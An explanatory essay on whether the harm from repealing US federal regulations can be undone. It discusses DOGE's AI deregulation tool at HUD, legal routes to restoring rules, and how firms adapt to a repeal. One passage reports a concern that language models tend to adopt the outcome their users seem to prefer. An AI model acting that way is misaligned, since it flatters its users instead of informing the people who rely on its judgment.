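# Can the harm from repealing a rule be undone, and how should AI advisors estimate it?

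## What deleting a rule means, and what could be undone

In the United States, a federal regulation is a binding requirement that an agency writes under powers Congress has given it by statute. For example, one regulation caps what a power plant may emit, and another forbids sex discrimination in mortgage assistance. Many regulations are protective, meaning that people would suffer some harm without them. To repeal a regulation, an agency strikes its text from the Code of Federal Regulations, the official compilation, and after that nobody has to obey it. A later government can often restore the text but cannot always restore what it protected. Recoverability means how far, how fast and at what cost people can undo the losses that follow a repeal.

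The question has become more pressing because some agencies have used AI systems since 2025 to review regulations in bulk and propose deletions. These systems are AI advisors, meaning that they recommend or assess repeals but people make the decisions.

### The tools that look for rules to delete

In July 2025 The Washington Post obtained a slide presentation from DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team that Elon Musk founded and had left that May. The slides, dated July 1, described a "DOGE AI Deregulation Decision Tool" that would scan about 200,000 federal regulations and pick out those the law no longer required. DOGE expected that about 100,000 of them could be cut. beSpacific's *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations* quotes the Post's report, which is the source of most of the numbers that circulated afterwards. One of these is DOGE's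 count of 1,083 sections of regulation at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) that the tool reached decisions on in less than two weeks. DOGE also credited the tool with "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

The Daily Beast's *DOGE Goons Use AI to Delete Hundreds of Federal Regulations* confused decisions with deletions. It described the 1,083 decisions as 1,083 regulations stripped away, which the Post had not reported. The Post confirmed a more modest claim through three HUD employees and documents, that an AI tool had gone through hundreds of lines of regulation, possibly more than 1,000, and suggested edits or deletions.

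The evidence of the tool's mistakes is thinner than the headlines about them. It rests on one passage, which Lambert reproduces in *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations*. An anonymous HUD employee told the Post that in a couple of places the tool had flagged wording as going beyond the statute when "the AI read the language wrong, and it is actually correct." This is one person's account, and nobody has published an error rate. Each false finding that a provision exceeds the statute puts a lawful provision on the list for deletion. HUD's spokesperson told the Post that the work was meant to add to staff judgment, not replace it.

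In August 2025 Wired reported on a tool called SweetREX, named for its main developer, Christopher Sweet, who had until recently been a third-year student at the University of Chicago. According to beSpacific's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX*, which excerpts the Wired story, DOGE associates built it at HUD, mostly on Google's Gemini models, and planned to take it to other agencies. The two names seem to refer to one tool or to successive versions of it. DOGE's slides use both names in the records that HUD later released.

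The legal group Democracy Forward obtained those records through freedom-of-information requests. The Lever published the first account of them in April 2026, which Jacobin also carried as *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation*. HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), the set of guides and slides for staff, describes how the review worked. Each row of a large spreadsheet held one section of a regulation. The language model received that section along with the statutes cited as its legal authority, and returned YES or NO in a column headed "Statutorily Required". A section marked NO would be deleted unless a reviewer objected. If the answer was YES, the reviewer was to look for clauses inside the section that could be deleted instead.

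Staff still made the final decision, but the form favored deletion. Reviewers learned that the proposed eliminations were "the default case". They had to write three or four sentences to keep a section the tool had marked for deletion, ideally explaining why it was essential, but only about one sentence to delete a section the tool would have kept. In FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, a person familiar with the records said this worried them even more because language models tend to adopt the outcome their users seem to prefer.

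Each YES or NO was based on nine criteria, which DOGE derived from an executive order and from *Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Four of the criteria concern legal authority, three concern burdens on business, innovation and the economy, and two cover redundant text and classifications by race. Only the fifth includes public benefits, through a "high-level policy consideration" of whether private costs outweigh them. None concerns whether the loss could be undone if a deletion turned out to be a mistake. The closest consideration was the choice of procedure. Reviewers were to recommend advance public comment for eliminations that might be controversial or "impactful", and a faster route for routine ones. But a deletion that does lasting damage may cause no controversy at the time if the people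 it exposes to harm don't know about it.

So the reported test was mainly whether a statute requires the rule. That is a real legal question, but the answer is almost no help in judging whether the harm from repeal could be undone. Congress often authorizes an agency to act without ordering it to, so a limit on a dangerous pollutant can get a NO, as can a filing requirement for a program that closed in 1994. The test works well only for rules that merely repeat their statute, because the statute still binds everyone after the rule is deleted.

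There is still a decent case for using AI on this material. McLaughlin and Scacchi, on the regulatory law blog Notice & Comment, point out that the federal code runs to more than 190,000 pages in 245 volumes, more than anyone can hold in mind, and that AI has already helped link every part of it to the statute behind it. Those links are useful both to people who want to keep rules and to people who want to cut them. A model's verdict on a rule is harder to check. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher 2026) proposes that agencies not rely on a model's output where verifying it would take as much work as doing the analysis from scratch. It is much harder for a lawyer to check that a rule fits all relevant precedent than to check whether it fits one court case, and verifying that "no statute requires this" looks more like the harder task.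 By HUD's description, the model saw only the statutes that the regulation itself cites, so it would not have seen a duty imposed by another law.

DOGE had meant to finish the program by January 20, 2026. In May, FedScoop reported that the records did not show whether HUD had written or rescinded any rule on the tool's advice. The tool was missing from HUD's public inventory of its AI uses, and the department did not answer questions about it. In July, the administration published a regulatory plan. *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* (Revell, 2026) reports that the plan targets 702 rules and projects $1.5 trillion in savings. This is not necessarily a smaller goal than DOGE's 100,000 regulations, because the units probably differ. DOGE may well have been counting sections, the unit in HUD's spreadsheet, and one rule in the plan can cover many sections.

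Use of the method has continued past the deadline. Ascher notes that the Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents. According to an article carried by Undark (2026), the Transportation Department planned to have Gemini write draft rules, and an official promised a draft in 20 minutes. By late July, *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) had reported concern that agencies would find AI-assisted decisions harder to explain and defend.

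### Three kinds of recovery

Suppose an AI advisor recommends deleting a rule, the agency agrees, and a few years later everyone regrets it. Restoring the rule would be only part of undoing the deletion.

*Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) describes hypothetical air pollution that would kill 200 people a year. In a made-up case using the same figure, a regulation requires power plants to filter their exhaust, and without the filters 200 more people die each year. A government repeals the regulation, and the plants stop filtering at once. Four years later, a new government puts the same regulation back into force, word for word. Rule recovery, which means getting an equivalent legal requirement back, is then complete.

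The plants have changed, though. Some scrapped their filters, the crews that maintained them have found other work, and one company has built a new plant with no room for the equipment. It takes three more years for the air to become as clean as it used to be. This is system recovery, the return of conduct, equipment, staff and institutions to their former state. In the example it is slow and expensive, but it eventually succeeds.

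By then the filters have been off for seven years, and 1,400 people have died. Harm recovery means healing, repairing or compensating for the harm done while the rule was absent. Some of those who fell ill will get better, a court or a fund might pay the families of the dead, and woodland that the smoke damaged may grow back over some decades. Residual harm is whatever remains after the rule is back and people have made every feasible repair. It includes all 1,400 deaths, which cannot be undone, even though the country was legally without the rule for only four years and restored it word for word.

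A repeal can also do little harm. If the filters are already paid for and cheap to run, the plants may leave them on after the repeal. Then the system stays in place, few people come to harm, and it hardly matters how long the text stays out of the code.

This is a working division, not an established standard in law or economics. Its main use is to keep the three cases separate, because people who call a repeal "reversible" often have only the text in mind, and the text is usually the easiest part to restore.

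### Why every loss is irreversible, and why that doesn't help

Sunstein begins by noting that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only one way. Someone who spends an afternoon playing tennis instead of working never gets that afternoon back. By the same reasoning, even a one-day repeal is irreversible, because that day has passed without the rule. But keeping the rule is equally irreversible in this sense, so this meaning of the word doesn't help anyone choose between the two.

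Whether an act can be undone also depends a great deal on how one describes it. If the government builds a highway in May, no later decision can change how the land was used that month, though the land may be farmland again some day. Similarly, after a repeal, it will always be true that the agency had no such rule in 2026, but the country can have such a rule again.

Sunstein thinks that people who worry about irreversible harm to the environment mean one of two more useful things. The first comes from economics and is about flexibility. When officials don't know how bad a harm will be but expect to learn more, an act that closes off their choices does harm beyond its direct effects. Economists call the value of keeping choices open option value, and officials may reasonably pay for it. Sunstein's main example is climate change. Some greenhouse gases stay in the air for centuries, so a government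 that waits for better evidence may find that acting on it has become far more expensive. In the filter example, officials lose this flexibility as the plants rebuild. If researchers discover in year six that the smoke is twice as deadly as anyone thought, the discovery is worth less than it would have been in year one.

Sunstein's second meaning comes from environmental ethics. Some things are qualitatively distinctive, so neither money nor anything else can substitute for them. If a species of tiger dies out, a payment equal to what people would have given to save it does not leave the world as it was. An artificial watercourse does not replace a wild river, even if it carries the same water. Sunstein does not hold that such things are infinitely valuable. People trade them off all the time, and will pay only so much to protect a beach. He claims only that losing them is different in kind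 from a cost, and that a decision-maker who treats the two as interchangeable has misunderstood what is being lost.

For repeals, the second meaning matters most to harm recovery, because harm recovery counts compensation as a form of repair. Paying a bereaved family is worthwhile, but an estimate that subtracts the payment from the death and reports no remaining harm is wrong. The first meaning lends itself to calculation because it supports a premium, which is extra spending on caution. Sunstein admits that the second gives no formula and is hard to apply. An AI advisor could reasonably express the first as a number, but it would have to describe the second in words and leave the weighing to people.

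Under either meaning, irreversibility alone is not enough to stop a decision. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, but the loss is too small to base policy on. Permanence makes a loss worse when the loss is real and large enough to matter.

### From yes or no to how far, how long and at what price

A "Reversible?" column in the SweetREX spreadsheet, with YES or NO filled in by the model, would be easy to add but nearly useless, because it would hide the interesting differences between repeals. Most rows would get a YES if the question were about the rule's text, since an agency can generally write a rule again, and every row would get a NO if it were about the days that pass without the rule.

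Sunstein suggests that reversibility is "a continuum, not a dichotomy", and that we should ask what reversal would cost. People can restore even lost forests, though the cost ranges from bearable to prohibitive. The time required also matters. A forestry service can treat a forest that grows back in 80 years as recoverable, but a 50-year-old who lives beside it has lost it for life. Many repairs are also incomplete. The lungs of a child who breathed the smoke, for example, may heal most of the way. A useful estimate would therefore cover the rule, the system and the harm separately, giving for each the share that could be recovered, how many years recovery would take, what it would cost and who would bear that cost. Readers could then distinguish a repeal where the rule recovers fully in two years but the harm recovers poorly over forty from one where everything is back in place by the following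 spring.

The National Environmental Policy Act already requires federal agencies to discuss "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" before they take certain actions. The duty is limited to environmental matters and is purely procedural, so an agency that has written its statement properly may go ahead anyway. Sunstein finds the best argument for it in a 1989 opinion by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge. Breyer reasoned that officials are reluctant to tear down what they have nearly finished, so a late analysis is likely to change nothing. The same worry applies to a review that makes 1,083 decisions in under two weeks and leaves someone to examine the consequences afterwards.

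### Keeping a rule can also cost what nobody gets back

None of this is an argument for keeping rules. Sunstein himself objects that precautionary thinkers tend to see permanent effects on only one side of a decision, when "irreversibilities" are usually on all sides.

If the filter rule stands, a plant may have to spend $100 million on equipment. If scientists then find that the pollutant was harmless, the company can't return the filters for a refund. Economists call such money a sunk cost, and this is what their technical literature normally means by an irreversible investment. The customers who paid more for electricity won't get those years back either, nor will the people a cheaper plant would have employed. A housing rule that makes a block of apartments too expensive to build leaves some families living somewhere worse for as long as it lasts, and repealing it later can't give children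 who have already grown up a childhood in a better home.

Keeping a protection can cause the same kind of harm it exists to prevent. Sunstein mentions that efforts to cut fossil fuel use may push a country toward nuclear power, which has permanent risks of its own. When environmental groups asked federal appeals courts to block logging roads, the courts made an exception for roads needed to remove diseased trees, because blocking them could let the infection spread through the national forests. Caution can also hurt people who cannot easily bear the loss. Sunstein observes that poor countries could gain the most from genetically modified crops, and so would lose the most from a ban.

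The case for repealing a rule depends a good deal on timing. Before companies have complied, the rule forces them to spend money they can't recover, and uncertainty about the harm can be a reason to delay that spending. Once the filters are installed, the $100 million is gone. Repeal then saves only the cost of running and replacing them, and if a later government reverses the repeal, some companies will pay for filters twice. The case for repeal can therefore be reasonable in a rule's first year and weak by its tenth, even if the science hasn't changed. Companies and households also make plans that rely on the rule, which further weakens the case for repealing it later.

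Flexibility also has drawbacks. Sunstein points out that people sometimes give something up to restrict their own choices, as Ulysses did with the Sirens, because they expect to be tempted or pressured later. If everyone expects a rule to disappear after the next election, a company has little reason to buy a filter that lasts thirty years. Making repeals easy to undo also makes it easier for companies to wait rules out, which means those rules protect fewer people even while they are in force.

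## The legal route to restoring a repealed rule

A US agency that wants to restore a repealed rule usually has to write it again. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 counts repealing a rule as a form of rulemaking, so an agency follows the same steps to create, repeal or restore one. Whether the agency may restore the rule, and how long that takes, depend mostly on how the earlier government removed it.

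### The steps and how long they take

The agency first publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and invites comments, commonly for one or two months. Staff then answer the main comments and revise the text, and the White House budget office reviews it if the rule is important. The agency publishes the final rule with its reasons, and the rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later. An agency may skip the comments for "good cause", such as an emergency, but courts interpret that exception narrowly. Opponents can sue once the rule is final. Meanwhile, companies prepare for the compliance date, when they must start following the rule.

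Judges can strike down a repeal that an agency has explained badly. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the Transportation Department had ordered carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts, starting with 1982 models. It repealed the order in 1981, arguing that most carmakers would choose automatic belts that drivers could detach, so the safety benefit was doubtful. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the repeal was arbitrary because the department had never considered requiring airbags alone. It also held that courts must judge a repeal by the same standard as a new rule, not by the more lenient standard they apply when an agency declines to act.

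State Farm, the insurer that had sued, won less than two years after the repeal, but carmakers still didn't have to install anything. The department wrote a replacement rule in 1984 that phased in the equipment from September 1986 and didn't cover all new cars until September 1989. The original rule would have covered all of them by the 1984 model year, so full coverage came about six years late even though the lawsuit succeeded.

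The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, examined 16 rules in *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) and found that they took about four years on average, with a range from about one year to nearly fourteen. In *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), it found that workplace safety standards between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average, with a range from 15 months to 19 years. Restoring a recent rule would probably take less time, because the agency can reuse much of the old research.

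Agencies can repeal rules faster than they create them. In 2009, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concluded that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and this endangerment finding was the legal basis for its limits on emissions from cars and trucks. According to a timeline from the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, EPA proposed to repeal the finding and the limits on August 1, 2025, and published the final repeal six and a half months later, on February 18, 2026. Creating them took much longer, though for part of that time the government in office did not want them. As Kranz, Jenks and Dewey recount in *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026), the Supreme Court told EPA in 2007 to decide properly whether greenhouse gases endanger the public, the finding followed in December 2009, and the first vehicle standards came in 2010.

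A repeal frees companies on the day it takes effect, but a restored rule usually gives them time to prepare, so people go without the protection for longer. For vehicle standards, the Clean Air Act requires EPA to give carmakers the time they need to develop and apply the technology, taking the cost into account.

### Suspensions and ordinary repeals

A suspension is the easiest form of removal to reverse. The rule stays in the code, but the agency postpones the date by which companies must comply. A waiver is similar but excuses only particular companies. The agency can end either one itself, and many expire automatically. The main obstacle is that the agency can extend a delay it likes.

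Courts sometimes block an agency's attempt to suspend or delay a rule, but not always. In June 2017, EPA suspended methane limits for oil and gas sites for 90 days. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, which hears challenges to national air pollution rules, struck down the suspension within a month. But in October 2025, the same court let steelmakers keep their extended deadlines under a hazardous air pollution rule while a lawsuit over the extension continued, according to Bloomberg Law's *Green Groups Lose Bid to Halt Deadline Extension for Steel Rule* (2025). Its judges sounded more skeptical of EPA's delay of methane deadlines in a hearing that Law360 covered in *DC Circ. Not Fan Of EPA's Citation Habits In Methane Appeal*.

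In an ordinary repeal, the agency accepts that the statute allows the rule but decides that the rule is bad policy. It can later change its mind. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an agency changing its policy need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one. The agency must acknowledge the change, give good reasons for it, and weigh how much people have relied on the existing policy. It must also address the factual findings behind the repeal. If it had found that filters cost twice as much as expected, it must explain why that figure was wrong or why the filters are worth the price.

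An agency's head can start restoring a repealed rule alone, though the White House can delay the process and a court can strike down the restored rule. Time is often the bigger problem, because a president who spends three years of a four-year term restoring a rule has little time left to defend it in court, and the next president may decline to defend it.

However, a rule can survive even when an administration declines to defend it. In June 2026, the D.C. Circuit rejected the Trump administration's attempt to undo a Biden-era limit on soot (King 2026, *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule*). The court also rejected arguments from industry groups and Republican-led states that EPA had lacked the power to issue the limit. An administration that still wants to remove the limit will have to propose a repeal and justify it.

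### Repeals that deny the agency's authority

An agency can also repeal a rule on the ground that the statute never allowed it. This argument alone doesn't bind the agency's later leaders, who can respond that their predecessors misread the law. The repeal becomes much harder to reverse if a court holds that the statute doesn't allow the rule.

For forty years under *Chevron* (1984), courts accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute as long as it was reasonable. Agencies could therefore base opposite policies on the same statute, and they switched between them as governments changed. *Loper Bright* (2024) ended this. Judges now decide for themselves what the Supreme Court called the "single, best meaning" of a statute, and agencies must then follow that reading whichever party is in power. Kranz and colleagues emphasize that the best reading is sometimes that Congress gave the agency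 discretion, in which case the agency can still change its policy within the limits Congress set.

The effect is clearest in the dispute over net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not favor some websites' traffic over others'. The Federal Communications Commission adopted strong rules in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024. The D.C. Circuit had upheld both the 2015 rules and most of the repeal under the same statute. In January 2025, another appeals court applied *Loper Bright* and held that the statute did not permit the restored rules. A future commission probably can't bring them back unless Congress or the Supreme Court acts.

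The legal argument for a repeal can prevail even after the government that made it has left office. In 2015, EPA issued the Clean Power Plan, which would have cut carbon emissions partly by shifting electricity generation from coal to cleaner sources. The first Trump administration repealed it in 2019, arguing that the Clean Air Act did not allow this method. The D.C. Circuit struck down the repeal in January 2021, just as an administration that favored climate regulation took office. But in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court reversed that decision because Congress had not clearly authorized EPA to require the shift. EPA could still regulate in other ways, and in 2024 it issued new standards based on capturing carbon at the plants themselves.

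Governments that want to keep rules can also use *Loper Bright*. If a court decides that a statute's best meaning allows or requires a protection, an agency can't later repeal that protection by claiming that the statute doesn't authorize it.

A NO from the DOGE tool means that no statute *requires* a section, not that a statute *forbids* it, so it supports an ordinary policy repeal at most. An agency that confuses the two in its official reasons may end up arguing in court for a permanent limit on its own power. This matters a great deal for large, contested rules but hardly at all for most minor deletions, because nobody will sue over them and so no judge will rule on the argument.

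### Disapproval by Congress

Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, agencies must send their new rules to Congress, which can cancel a rule by passing a resolution of disapproval that the president signs. The resolution needs only a simple majority in each house, and the Senate minority cannot block the vote. Congress has roughly 60 days of session to act. Rules that agencies finish near the end of a session get a new period in the next one, so a new government can cancel many rules from its predecessor's last months.

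After Congress disapproves a rule under the Congressional Review Act, the agency may not issue one that is "substantially the same" unless a new law authorizes it. Unlike the disapproval, that law can be filibustered, so it normally needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. This makes restoring a rule much harder than cancelling it. The Act also restricts court review, so judges have had little chance to settle how different a new version must be. Agencies have sometimes issued new versions anyway. In 2017, Congress disapproved a Securities and Exchange Commission rule requiring oil and mining companies to disclose their payments to governments. The Commission issued a looser version in 2020 because another statute still required a rule on the subject.

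EPA may have the same problem with methane. In 2022 Congress imposed a charge on excess methane emissions from oil and gas companies. In 2025 it rejected EPA's rule for collecting the charge, then delayed the charge itself for ten years. If the charge takes effect, EPA will need a new rule that is not substantially the same as the one Congress rejected.

A Supreme Court decision that an agency has no authority over a subject restricts the agency more than disapproval does, because it rules out every version of a rule on that subject. The statutory bar that follows disapproval has no expiry date, but it covers only close copies of one rule.

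Congress can also use the Act to restore a protection, because a repeal counts as a rule too. The first Trump administration rolled back methane limits for oil and gas sites in September 2020. Congress disapproved the rollback in June 2021, which restored the earlier limits about nine months after their removal. No agency had to propose a rule or collect comments. The Act also helps protect the restored limits by barring EPA from issuing substantially the same rollback again. By contrast, EPA's own new methane rules, which went further than the old ones, were not final until 2024.

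This restoration was possible only because one party had just won the presidency and both houses of Congress, and the rollback had come late enough in the previous term. A government that takes office in January 2029 could not reverse the endangerment repeal this way, because EPA finished it in February 2026, too early in the preceding term.

### The endangerment finding in court

EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the endangerment repeal the largest deregulatory action in American history. EPA gave several separate reasons for the repeal. It argued that the Clean Air Act covers only pollution that harms people locally or regionally, that new American vehicles emit too little to count as a cause of climate harm, and that EPA must consider cost and effectiveness before making any such finding. It also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress before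 an agency takes on a matter of vast economic and political importance. Finally, it argued that vehicle standards are futile because, by its own modeling, emissions from American vehicles would add only 0.037°C of warming and 1.4 centimeters of sea level rise by 2100.

EPA had also proposed arguing that climate science was too uncertain to support the finding, but it dropped this argument from the final version. Kranz and colleagues think it probably did so because the argument was legally weak. A federal court had found that the Energy Department broke the law on advisory committees when it set up the group whose report EPA was relying on. The remaining reasons are harder to reverse. A later EPA can answer a scientific argument with better evidence, but evidence can't overturn a Supreme Court ruling on what the statute means. Kranz and colleagues believe that EPA wants such a ruling to prevent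 a future administration from regulating these gases.

EPA's opponents have a strong precedent. In 2003, EPA refused to regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles for much the same reasons it gives now, and the Supreme Court rejected those reasons in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). The Court held that the gases are air pollutants under the Act, and that a small step can still be worthwhile. The first issue in the states' *Statement of Issues* (2026) is whether binding precedent of this kind rules out the repeal. Opponents also object on procedural grounds that EPA based its futility argument on modeling it did after the comment period closed, so nobody could respond to it.

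The repeal took effect on April 20, 2026, as E&E News reported in *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*. A group of young people then asked the D.C. Circuit to block it during the lawsuit, which would have brought the vehicle limits back at once. By their own estimate, leaving the repeal in force would add 942 million metric tons of carbon dioxide from the cars sold in the meantime (Guillén 2026, *Youth seek to block EPA repeal of climate endangerment finding*).

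On October 5, 2026, the court refused. It also refused to pause the case while EPA considered requests to reopen the repeal, and gave the parties 30 days to propose a format for their written arguments, according to the docket in Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (2026). Our Children's Trust, which represents the young people, stresses in *Venner v. EPA* that the court did not rule on whether the repeal was lawful. Several outcomes are therefore still possible, and they would leave a later government in very different positions.

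| What the courts decide | What happens to the finding and the vehicle standards | What a later government could do |
|---|---|---|
| EPA followed the wrong procedure | Both return, unless the court leaves the repeal in force while EPA corrects its mistake | Keep or rewrite them, if the present EPA has not repealed them again by then |
| The repeal contradicts *Massachusetts* | Both return | Keep or tighten them |
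| EPA may drop the standards as futile, but the finding stands | Only the finding returns | Write new standards, with new evidence on their costs and effects |
| The D.C. Circuit accepts that EPA lacks authority, and the Supreme Court declines the case | Both stay repealed | Try again, but probably lose in the D.C. Circuit unless its full bench or the Supreme Court disagrees |
| The Supreme Court accepts that EPA lacks authority | Both stay repealed | Ask Congress for a new law |

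Analysts told Bloomberg Government, in *EPA Endangerment Rollback Primed for Lengthy Legal Road Ahead* (2026), that the case was almost certain to reach the Supreme Court. None of the five justices in the *Massachusetts* majority remains on the Court, and the administration seems to want the case heard there. Jeff Holmstead, a lawyer at Bracewell, called a win for EPA in the D.C. Circuit "in some ways" the worst possible outcome for the administration (quoted in Bracewell, 2026). The Supreme Court might then see no need to take the case, and only a lower court's ruling would support EPA's reading.

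The administration may soon use the same argument against other rules. Chemnick (2026), in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump’s next climate rollback*, reported in August that a repeal of carbon limits on power plants had been under White House review since May, and that people briefed on the strategy expected it to deny EPA's authority there too. A ruling on vehicles could therefore decide much of what a later government may do about power plants.

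The argument also creates a problem for the administration in a separate Supreme Court case, where the Justice Department has sided with oil companies against the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, which are seeking damages for climate harm under state law. The department argues that state courts should stay out because regulating greenhouse gases is EPA's job, but EPA says it isn't. The department addresses this conflict in a footnote, noting that EPA has not repealed its finding for sources such as power plants. Kranz and colleagues note that industry mostly did not ask for the endangerment repeal, and that many companies worried about more lawsuits and state rules. If those suits go ahead, they could put some pressure on emissions while the federal rule is missing, but damages for past harm are a poor substitute for a national limit that carmakers can plan around.

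### Staff, data and enforcement

An agency still has much work to do after a favorable ruling, and it may no longer have the people to do it. EPA eliminated its Office of Research and Development in July 2025, according to e-mc2.gr's *EPA Rescinds Finding That Greenhouse Gas Emissions Harm Human Health*. The office guided the science behind the agency's decisions and led its assessments of the health risks of chemicals. A later government could formally set up a new office within months, but it would take longer to hire toxicologists, many of whom will have found other jobs, and to finish the studies they left behind.

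How much this loss slows a restoration depends on who else does the science. For greenhouse gases, it may not matter much, because the National Academies of Sciences sent EPA a full review of the evidence in September 2025, and a future EPA could build a new finding on it. But if EPA's own scientists were the only people assessing the risks of an obscure industrial solvent, the agency would have to redo that work before it could defend a new limit in court.

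Missing data can also make a rule harder to restore. Many rules require companies to measure and report their emissions, and a company may stop measuring once the rule is repealed. If the repeal lasts four years, the agency may have no record of emissions for that period. That would make it harder to show that conditions got worse, or to set a limit that companies can realistically meet. If the agency relies on guesses instead, the companies' lawyers can use *State Farm* to challenge its decision.

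Enforcement is the last step and is easy to overlook, because a rule can be back in the code without anyone checking that companies obey it. Inspectors need training and laboratories need equipment, and Congress has to fund both. A company that expects no inspection for two years may reasonably wait that long to buy a filter.

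## How firms and people adapt, and what they come to rely on

By the time an agency restores a rule, companies and households have adjusted to its absence. Some have thrown out equipment or built new plants, and some would lose money under the old requirement. Molk and Rowell (2016) argue in *Reregulation and the Regulatory Timeline* that each decision to regulate or deregulate changes the costs and benefits of the next one, so they object to the common picture of regulation as a switch that governments flip on and off. They call the traces that earlier decisions leave "vestigial effects" and use "reregulation" to mean regulating something again after deregulating it.

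### The smokestack monitors

Molk and Rowell imagine a rule that requires an industry to put pollution monitors on its smokestacks. One regulator adopts the rule, another repeals it ten years later, and a third considers bringing it back five years after that.

| Decision | Cost of requiring monitors | Benefit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First regulation (year 0) | 9 | 10 | +1 |
| Deregulation (year 10) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
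| Reregulation (year 15) | 4 | 6 | +2 |

At the start, companies must buy emissions monitors, so the rule costs 9. Ten years later they own the monitors, and keeping the rule costs only 2, mostly for upkeep. By then companies are in the habit of watching their emissions, and the regulator judges that requiring monitoring for another decade would add a benefit of 1. The rule now fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, so the regulator repeals it.

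By year 15 the cost has risen to 4, because parts are harder to find, trained staff have moved on, and demand for monitors has dropped. That is less than half the original cost, because some of the old monitors are still on the smokestacks. The benefit has risen to 6, because companies have become less careful, more people live near the smokestacks, and new research suggests that the emissions are worse for health than previously thought.

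The repeal accounts for only part of the rise from 1 to 6. People would probably have moved nearby anyway, and scientists would have done the same research. The repeal changed the companies' habits, the supply of parts and the number of trained staff. An estimate of recoverability has to separate those changes from the ones that would have happened under the rule too.

The table also leaves out the harm done between years 10 and 15. Every row counts effects only from the date of a decision onward, so people who fell ill during those years are not included. Reregulation has the highest net benefit of the three decisions partly because conditions had got worse, so the +2 is not evidence that the repeal did little damage.

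The repeal did produce some useful knowledge. In year 10 the regulator had to guess how companies would behave without the rule, and by year 15 everyone could see how they had behaved. Molk and Rowell mention several American cities that deregulated taxis in the 1970s and 1980s and came to regard it as a failure. Many brought the old rules back, but some wrote new ones that kept part of what had worked in the open market.

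### What makes going back cheaper or dearer

Some vestigial effects make a rule easier to restore, such as the leftover monitors and the data an agency collected under the old rule. If a government strips an agency of its powers but keeps its staff and offices, a later government mainly has to give the powers back. If it abolishes the agency instead, the later government has to set up a new one, give it legal authority and collect new data.

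A government that repeals a rule therefore has some control over how hard the rule will be to restore. It can keep collecting the monitoring data at little cost, or it can deliberately make restoration expensive. Molk and Rowell don't think that making reversal more expensive is always an abuse. Some good policies impose burdens now and bring benefits much later, and an impatient successor might scrap them before the benefits arrive unless they have some protection.

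If the cost of going back rises high enough, it causes lock-in, which means that going back is unlikely for legal, political or economic reasons. Molk and Rowell illustrate economic lock-in with another set of made-up numbers. A later government can choose policy Y, worth 2, or policy Z, worth 1. If an earlier government has added 3 to the cost of Y, Y is worth −1, so the later government will pick Z even though no law forbids Y.

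New investment is one source of such costs. In the filter example, while the rule was gone, one company built a plant with no room for filters. A government restoring the rule can make the company rebuild, pay it to rebuild, or exempt existing plants and accept the extra pollution. Molk and Rowell observe that governments usually compensate companies or exempt them. Electricity regulators, for example, typically let power producers recover the "stranded costs" of investments that a rule change would otherwise have made unprofitable. Those producers had invested under regulation and wanted protection from deregulation, but companies that invest after a repeal have the same reason to ask for protection if the rule returns.

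Investment can also protect a rule from repeal. New York City limited the number of taxi licenses, and by the mid-2010s a license cost more than $1 million. Opening the market to everyone would wipe out much of the license holders' investment, so the city would face demands for compensation from a fairly small group that could organize easily.

Repeal can also change the structure of an industry. Until 1978 a federal board controlled American airlines' fares and routes. Molk and Rowell cite Michael Levine's argument that those controls never returned partly because deregulation had made the airlines so different from one another. Dissimilar companies have trouble agreeing on what to ask the government for. Many passengers were happy with this lock-in because competition brought cheaper tickets.

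The evidence is thinnest for lost expertise. In the smokestack example, Molk and Rowell only assume that trained staff gradually leave. EPA did lose expertise when it closed its research office in 2025, but the closure is too recent to show how much that loss will slow a restoration.

Finally, relaxing a rule can create a group that will defend the relaxation. Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older and disabled people, pays for remote patient monitoring, in which a device at home sends readings to a clinic. The agency that runs Medicare planned to stop paying for monitoring by outside companies. *CMS postpones RPM payment halt for 2 years* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the agency postponed this until 2029 after an outcry from the virtual care industry. By contrast, people who breathe slightly dirtier air after a repeal rarely have an industry to speak for them, and many don't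 know that anything has changed.

### Reliance before and after a repeal

People have a reliance interest if they made plans expecting the law to stay the same. While the filter rule is in force, a family may buy a house near the power plant because the air is clean, and a company may spend $100 million on filters because its competitors have to install them too. Repealing the rule upsets both plans. After the repeal, another company builds a plant without filters, workers take jobs there, and a town budgets for the taxes the plant will pay, so restoring the rule upsets their plans as well.

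Reliance on a rule is a reason not to repeal it, but once people adapt to the repeal, their new reliance becomes a reason not to restore the rule. This happens faster when people invest quickly and believe the repeal will last. A company that expects the next government to restore the rule may leave its filters in place, which creates little new reliance.

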